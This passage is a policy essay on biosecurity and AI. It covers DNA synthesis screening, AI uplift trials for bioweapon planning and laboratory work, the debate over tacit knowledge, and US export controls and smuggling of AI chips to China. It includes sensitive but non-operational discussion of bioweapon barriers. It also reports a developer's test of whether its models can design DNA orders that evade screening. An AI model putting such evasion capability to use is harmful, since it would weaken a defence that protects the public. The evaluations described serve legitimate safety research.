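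Even if the industry meets both numerical targets, a persistent buyer would have a fair chance of getting the DNA. Screening would therefore be a poor sole defence against a pandemic, but IFP wants it to give governments time to develop vaccines, protective equipment and other defences. A buyer who gets the DNA also still has to complete the rest of the project.

Governments will also need to test enough companies to know whether they have met the targets. If NIST tested 30 randomly chosen companies and 27 caught the dangerous order, the success rate would be 90 percent, but the industry's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent. Testing 160 companies, 80 percent of the present number, would narrow the range to roughly 84 to 94 percent.

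Reaching the coverage target depends more on other countries than on the United States. If every company in the United States and the European Union screened, coverage would be about 36 percent, well below the level at which the model shows much benefit. Adding every company in China would bring it to about 70 percent, and the rest would have to come from other countries. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore recommends putting screening on the agenda of talks between the two governments. It argues that neither has a strong reason to object, since the rules would cost AI developers little and each side could verify compliance fairly easily.

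American purchasing rules may also have some effect abroad without a treaty. Hopkins suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP found at least one example under the 2024 framework, a German provider that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

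## Whether AI advice matters while materials stay hard to get

Someone who obtains synthetic DNA still has to do the laboratory work, and AI models can now explain much of that work. Sceptics reply that weapon makers never lacked explanations, because journals, textbooks and online videos have long contained the relevant science. Materials, equipment and practical skill have stayed scarce, so on this view a model that supplies more information changes little.

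*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides a biological project into a planning phase and a physical phase, and notes that much of what a chatbot can tell a planner is already widely available. Scientific papers are an especially rich source because scientists write them so that others can repeat the work. A chatbot may appeal to non-experts mainly because it is easy to use.

The argument assumes that the other steps stay hard and that AI does not make them easier. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that cheaper DNA, standard kits and common laboratory equipment have lowered material barriers that once worked as a "passive" defence. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots.) Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We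 Asked*, a series based on interviews with laboratory veterans, says AI can help with more than science by improving a group's planning, coordination and purchasing.

AI may also affect the controls on materials. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA orders that would get past screening and work as intended. None of the models it tested in May 2025 could do both. In September 2026, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this score predicts success in a real laboratory and plans to retire the test.

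The argument from scarce materials is strongest for nuclear weapons, because no amount of advice can replace enriched uranium. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who has interviewed American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, is a leading sceptic about AI and biological weapons, but she thinks the main barrier is expertise rather than scarce materials. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that analysts wrongly apply a nuclear way of thinking to biology, where the materials and equipment are dual-use goods on open sale. The sceptics' case for biology is therefore mostly that written information cannot replace skill, a claim researchers can test.

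### Who gains most from advice

In the chain model of acquisition, doubling the chance of passing one step doubles the chance of completing the project, however hard the other steps are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of getting the laboratory work right from 20 to 40 percent. The chance of success then rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent for an outsider with a 1 percent chance of getting the materials and equipment, and from 18 to 36 percent for a scientist who already works in a suitable laboratory and has a 90 percent chance of getting them.

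Both chances have doubled, but the scientist's rose by 90 times as much as the outsider's. If the outsider has no way to get the materials, the advice does not help. The bottleneck argument is therefore reassuring about most outsiders but much less so about people with laboratory access.

Forecasters also expect other obstacles to reduce the effect of AI advice. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) about uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model compared with the tools they had before. The forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

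### Trials on paper and on computers

To measure uplift, researchers usually give one group an AI model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare the results. Anthropic described such a trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The AI groups used versions of Claude without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

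The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, and the Opus 4 group scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42 percent. A 2023 experiment with a similar design but older models found no significant difference.

In its analysis, Anthropic treated a fivefold uplift as the threshold for significant additional risk and anything up to 2.8 times as acceptable. Opus 4 fell within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and released the model with them. This caution made sense because the groups were so small. If the 13-point margin Anthropic gives for both averages is the spread of individual scores, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.7.

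The research group Epoch AI reached a similar view of the decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Epoch did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because the tests arguably missed important physical bottlenecks. But the tests did show that the risk was plausible, and Epoch considered Anthropic's precautions largely justified.

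Computer-based tasks have shown a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

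### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

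The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Share who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. With so few successes, this is weak evidence that AI has no effect, since the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the group without AI, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

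The secondary results mostly favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though only the cell result among regular attenders was statistically significant. They grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

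The participants' habits help explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner but chose the right ones about as often as the other group. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the group's confidence in AI's usefulness fell between the second week and the eighth.

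*Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by a trial co-author at METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters. They had predicted that 12 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Several then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. A trial of 2025 models cannot show how far the much stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice.

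### Why a better plan may not mean a better result

A written plan earns partial credit, so a score of 63 percent does not mean that 63 percent of the plans would have worked. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical mistake. If a plan improves at four steps and still fails at a fifth, its score rises while its chance of success stays at zero. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, instruments measured whether the cells were alive and whether the DNA was correct.

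The two kinds of trial also test different abilities. A model can write much of a plan itself, and the user needs only enough judgement to keep the good parts. In a laboratory, the user has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to help, so there are more points at which good advice can fail.

Neither trial tested whether AI helps someone get scarce materials. Anthropic's participants only wrote about acquiring them. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, and they caution that their results do not show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. Their trial therefore most closely represents a novice who has gained access to a good laboratory. A large uplift measured there would overstate the danger from an outsider who would have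 to build one.

### The case for tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her case largely on the history of state programmes, which had money, materials and excellent scientists but still struggled. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute, Vector, with leading virologists from the nearby university. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another site trained them. Veterans of the American programme, which had started from scratch, told her that it took about two decades to understand the agents well enough to use them as weapons.

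Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon developed in Russia, but still took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original scientists came to work beside them, and they then had to spend years adapting the process to local equipment and conditions.

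She concludes that tacit knowledge is more than a set of tips that an expert could write down. Some of it is held by individuals, who may not know they have it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organization arranges its work and helps its staff learn, which is difficult for a group that has to stay secret. Experience with one organism is also of limited use with another, so a group that fails and switches agents largely has to start again.

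AI could supply more instructions without supplying any of this. She adds that beginners cannot tell when instructions are wrong, which fits the trouble novices had assembling DNA in the laboratory trial.

Her account also suggests that controls on materials can slow a secret programme even if it eventually gets every item on its list. If export controls prevent the programme from buying everything it wants from one good supplier, it has to combine equipment and materials that may not suit one another. Making them work together takes more research and skill, and exposes gaps in the staff's knowledge.

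The Soviet and American programmes are limited as evidence about AI. They aimed to produce dependable weapons in military quantities, a higher standard than some attackers would set. They also ended before AI models were available, so they show how slowly people learned from documents and colleagues, but not how much faster people might learn with an assistant that answers questions when the work goes wrong.

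### The case that the barrier is overstated

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, of the research organization RAND, made the opposing case in a 2025 paper. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the paper, they want analysts to stop presuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They divide that knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that people can put much of it into words, which a model can then pass on. They think AI companies have underestimated the risk by relying on the tacit-knowledge barrier, and that the leading models of late 2024 could already give meaningful help.

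Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built and set off a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned largely from the internet. His notes show that he chose between alternatives, dealt with practical constraints and worked through repeated problems, as well as following instructions. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the cell culture and molecular biology that scientists use with animal viruses.

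Breivik's success shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work alone, but one success is not enough to estimate how many people fail. He also worked with chemicals, while biologists work with living organisms, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers far less predictable. Small differences in water, air or handling can change how organisms behave. The claim that his work was harder than virology therefore needs direct evidence.

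The laboratory trial provides some evidence for each side, on different tasks. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the novices who had only the internet managed it. An earlier pilot by Anthropic, with eight participants, also found that novices did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without AI. Brent and McKelvey are right that some supposedly tacit skills are easy to pick up. But only about one in 17 of all the novices in the trial completed the three core tasks, fewer than the experts had expected, so the longer sequence was still a serious barrier.

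### Judgements about the models of 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Such a team already has money and equipment, so scarce materials are a much weaker safeguard against it.

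Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, partly as a precaution, but not the higher one. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The tests of Mythos 5.1 in September suggest that AI can make up for much of a scientist's missing specialist knowledge, at least in planning. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other three teams beat one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine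 participants who rated the task said it would have been impossible without the model.

Specialists still noticed details the model had missed. In separate tests, experts found that it made overly optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and rarely produced new ideas. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these mistakes. The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time.

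In November Anthropic reached the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that these methods would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

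The decisions also depend on the judgment of a few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the evaluations of that model may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

These exercises tested planning and design, so they don't show how much the 2026 models would help with laboratory work. Trials with experts would be especially useful, because experts are more likely to have a laboratory and to recognize bad advice. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and will come first. METR wants researchers to begin designing such trials now, though experts are harder to recruit and success is harder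 to define when the work is new.

In a report quoted by the news outlet WDBO, Anthropic said its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company said the evidence is no longer certain for its current models.

### How many people already have the skill and equipment

If AI advice is most useful to people who already have a laboratory, the risk depends partly on how many such people there are. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genetic material of viruses. Matt Sharkey, of RAND, began with academic biologists. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, also counted scientists and technicians in industry.

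| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 | 400,000 to 700,000 |
| Skill and equipment | 20,000 to 30,000 have both | 1 in 10 has the knowledge for a critical step; 1 in 10 laboratories has the equipment |
| Further condition | A third could work out the method unaided | 1 in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough |
| Result | 6,000 to 10,000 in universities | 40 to 70 |

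Sharkey thought including the private sector could multiply his result by 1.5 to 3, giving 9,000 to 30,000 people. His total is at least a hundred times Montague's, although he started with a much smaller group. The two disagreed mainly about how hard the critical step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night. Both figures are rough, and Olvera uses the higher one only as an order of magnitude.

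Montague's result is probably too low because he multiplies his conditions as though they were independent, but people who know how to do specialized work tend to be in laboratories equipped for it. If everyone with the knowledge also had the equipment, his total would be 400 to 700. The condition about working unsupervised would still exclude 99% of people.

The estimates also give a rough idea of what AI could change. If a model could explain the method to everyone with the skill and equipment, Sharkey's academic total would triple, to between 20,000 and 30,000. If it could supply the missing knowledge to everyone in Montague's starting group, his total would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. These are upper limits, since the laboratory trial suggests that people often fail to turn advice into skill. Advice also would not give anyone equipment or months of unsupervised access.

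Very few capable people want to cause such harm. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, and notes that an attacker can usually achieve more with a gun or a bomb, which is cheaper and easier to control. But Bruce Ivins, the possible perpetrator, was a senior researcher who had a laboratory, access to pathogens and the skill to handle them.

### Using a laboratory without owning one

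Both estimates count people who have access to a laboratory through their work. A contract laboratory carries out experiments for paying customers, and an automated one uses robots to follow a customer's instructions. Either could reduce the customer's need to own equipment and have manual skill, because the laboratory's staff or robots would do the work. A model's advice would then be more useful to an outsider, whose main contribution would be good instructions.

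*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, describes early cases in ordinary research in which AI designs the experiments and people carry them out. GovAI thinks automated laboratories may later allow models to run experiments and learn from the results, which would help a sophisticated user test dangerous designs faster.

A customer who rents a laboratory also gives up some secrecy, because the laboratory can ask who the customer is and what the work is for, as a DNA supplier can. If equipment becomes easy to hire, only these checks will keep it from people who would misuse it, and scarcity that was partly intrinsic will have become legal.

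Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* (2026) concludes that physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". Dangerous work still requires laboratories, specialized instruments and trained people, but insiders and compromised suppliers can help people get around those requirements, and the report forecasts that AI and automation will reduce some of them. The bottlenecks do seem to be weakening, given the falling cost of DNA and the growth of automation, but how quickly is much less certain. The report's claim that AI can substitute for tacit knowledge rests partly on models' high scores on virology tests, which did not predict well what novices could do in the laboratory.

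The Belfer report recommends a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers, approval before purchase and a record of each owner and transfer. This would make it harder for an outsider to set up a private laboratory. Customers of a contract laboratory never buy the equipment, so the licence would also have to require the laboratory to check its customers. Scientists who already work in a licensed laboratory would have passed those checks, and only their colleagues and employers could notice if they misused the equipment.

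## AI chips: a scarce input that export law allocates

Developers need advanced chips to train and run AI models. The largest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Since 2022 the United States has limited which advanced chips Chinese companies can get, hoping to slow China's progress in AI.

Controls on chips can therefore work even if some chips are smuggled. A few thousand smuggled chips barely change what a large country can do, whereas plutonium controls have failed if enough for one bomb gets out. Carnegie argued that selling China several million H200s, a powerful chip from the American company Nvidia, would matter far more than selling it a few hundred thousand.

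### Why few companies can make the chips

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Each chip contains logic dies, the silicon that does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply the logic dies with data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the HBM produced outside China. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. Each stage is a chokepoint, and a country that wants to make its own AI chips has to master all of them.

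China has not yet done so. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, mass-produces chips with about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Export rules cause part of this scarcity by keeping SMIC from buying the best machines. But even companies that face no restrictions have struggled to match TSMC, so repealing the rules would not quickly create many new manufacturers. It would let Chinese companies compete with everyone else for a limited supply of chips.

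The United States can control goods made abroad because American technology is used at almost every stage of production. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a machine built entirely overseas can need an American licence if it is based on American designs or software. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that rules issued in December 2024 extend this control to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip. Exporters must presume that every foreign chipmaking machine contains one.

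### Performance limits and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. The Bureau later said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China that stayed within the limits.

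In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange limit and added a test of performance relative to chip size. According to the Bureau, its policy of normally refusing licences now covered all 22 countries under an American arms embargo. It also began requiring licences for exports to some other countries, because of reports that chips were reaching China through them, but it would normally approve those licences.

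Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the next restriction. Those chips had about as much computing capacity as 220,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which first shipped in 2022.

In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20 as well, but it reversed course that summer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales had to resume so that China would again ship materials it had withheld, which other countries' industries need. In September the Chinese government told its companies not to buy Nvidia's products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025).

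### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Export rules on chips affect how much compute China has now, while those on chipmaking equipment affect its later production. The 2022 and 2023 rules covered both. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the December 2024 package was the third round of controls. It added more than 140 companies and organizations to the Entity List, which names buyers who need special licences, and introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

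In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security ended an arrangement that had let a few foreign chipmakers send equipment to their factories in China without individual licences. Its *News and Updates* (2026) says the Bureau will license what these factories need to keep operating, but not what they would need to expand or upgrade.

The Bureau has also punished suppliers. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million because its South Korean subsidiary had shipped machines worth $126 million to a listed Chinese company. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. The shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, at least three years before the settlement.

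### The H200 and China's limits on imports

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, but almost six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

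The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review, under several conditions. China could receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers had received. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The United States would also collect a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the country on their way to China.

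Almost no H200s were delivered for several months. By May, the US had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials wanted to support domestic chipmakers and reportedly feared that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

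The first deliveries came in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter.

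On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no reason and had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. At about $25,000 a chip, the price in one case that Epoch lists, those sales would cover fewer than 100,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong must have been unsold or missing from that quarter's figures.

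Chinese import policy kept most H200 chips out of China, even though the United States had approved sales to Chinese companies under its export law. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies have rented compute in foreign data centres, particularly in Southeast Asia, and until recently the American rules appeared to allow this. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* summarizes an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), which estimated that this rented capacity made up about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents available to China in 2026. IFP forecast that it would reach 2.8 million of 8.8 million, or nearly a third, by the end of 2027.

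A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop that growth. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that the threshold is about 758 H100s, so it allows small customers but not the training of a leading model. Sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre's operator refuses to tell them, the seller is presumed to have known of the forbidden use.

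The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company. The Bureau cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain licences for Chinese customers above the threshold. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the Trump administration had never enforced.

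Two things may weaken the new rule. It does not cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. The Bureau also says its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this renting, a claim that surprised companies that had built data centres for that purpose. If those companies challenge the claim, the dispute could distract from enforcing the new rule.

| What a Chinese company might seek | American position in December 2026 |
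|---|---|
| Nvidia's newest chips | Sales barred |
| H200 and similar chips | Licences possible, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Compute rented from a foreign data centre | Supplying the data centre requires a licence above the threshold |
| Advanced chipmaking machines and HBM | Controlled |

### How many chips smugglers have delivered

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total compute at that time, the low end about a fifth, and the high end more than half. These figures exclude rented chips outside China.

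Every smuggled chip leaves a lawful supply chain and reaches a Chinese user, so Epoch estimated the total twice, once from chips diverted and once from chips received in China. For the diversion estimate, it collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. Its median estimate was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

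The resale estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists had counted dozens of sellers and reported the size of some orders. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for their yearly sales, then added an allowance for chips that buyers obtained outside this market. This gave a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

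Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which is the share of diverted compute that investigators or journalists have found. Epoch's median is about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. Multiplying 530,000 by 25 percent suggests that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If that figure is fixed, the total depends entirely on the detection rate.

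| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 217,000 |
| 80% | 163,000 |

This is simpler than Epoch's simulation, which varies several inputs at once, but produces nearly as wide a range. Epoch had little direct evidence for the detection rate and based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The comparison is reasonable because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier transactions, but nobody has checked whether it holds for chips.

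Two allegations make up almost 90% of the diversion total. The larger comes from American prosecutors, who accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The prosecutors specify that servers worth $510 million reached China, and other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did. The other comes from Bloomberg, which reported that a Singaporean cloud company had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at the company's sites. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. If both allegations proved unfounded, the diversion estimate would fall sharply, but the resale estimate would remain.

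The combined figure is also less precise than its range suggests. Epoch averaged random draws from the two estimates, which narrowed the range. Averaging also raised the median because both distributions have long upper tails, so the result is closer to the resale estimate even though Epoch gave the diversion estimate more weight. Averaging reduces error most when the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but these may be related because both estimates rely on news investigations.

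Other researchers have estimated lower medians within Epoch's range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended CNAS's work to 2025.

| Period | Earlier median, in H100-equivalents | Epoch's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

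The estimates differ partly because Epoch assumes that smugglers handled newer and more powerful chips, but all of them imply that smuggling grew in 2025. Epoch attributes some of the growth to the tighter rules. According to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in the roughly three months when the H20 was restricted. Stricter rules let smugglers charge more, so some of the banned compute still gets in.

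### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would total 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

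Much of this output depends on foreign components. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese companies can make in large quantities, which limits the work those chips are good for. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

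Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could give it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar conclusion from assumptions chosen to favour Huawei. It put Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027.

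The shortage is visible in China's data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of the cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few good chips.

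One pair of sites is weak evidence about national totals, since a country can spread its chips over many buildings. But Horinger's size helps show how much smuggling matters, because Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled compute would fill eight sites that large.

### The American lead in compute and in models

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* estimated how much H200 sales would change the balance of AI compute produced in 2026. The results depend on how much China would buy and on whether American companies use FP4, a less precise number format that makes Blackwell chips faster. The H200 cannot calculate in FP4.

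| Scenario | American advantage in compute produced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, without FP4 | 1.3 to 4.0 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, with FP4 | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 instead of 1.3, but this doesn't affect the argument. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of legal sales, because the sales scenarios include some smuggled Blackwell chips and the first row includes none, but the effect would still be large. IFP calculated that with H200s, Chinese developers could build training computers as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more.

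Neither extreme happened. China received few H200s but continued to rent and smuggle chips. In October 2026, IFP estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much training compute as China and found that the leading Chinese models were about 6.5 months behind.

A 16-fold difference in compute has produced a fairly short delay, partly because gains in efficiency keep reducing the hardware a given model needs. Chinese companies also shorten the delay by training their models on the outputs of American ones, which chip controls do not prevent. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's estimate that, without this practice, the compute gap would imply an American lead of about 13 months.

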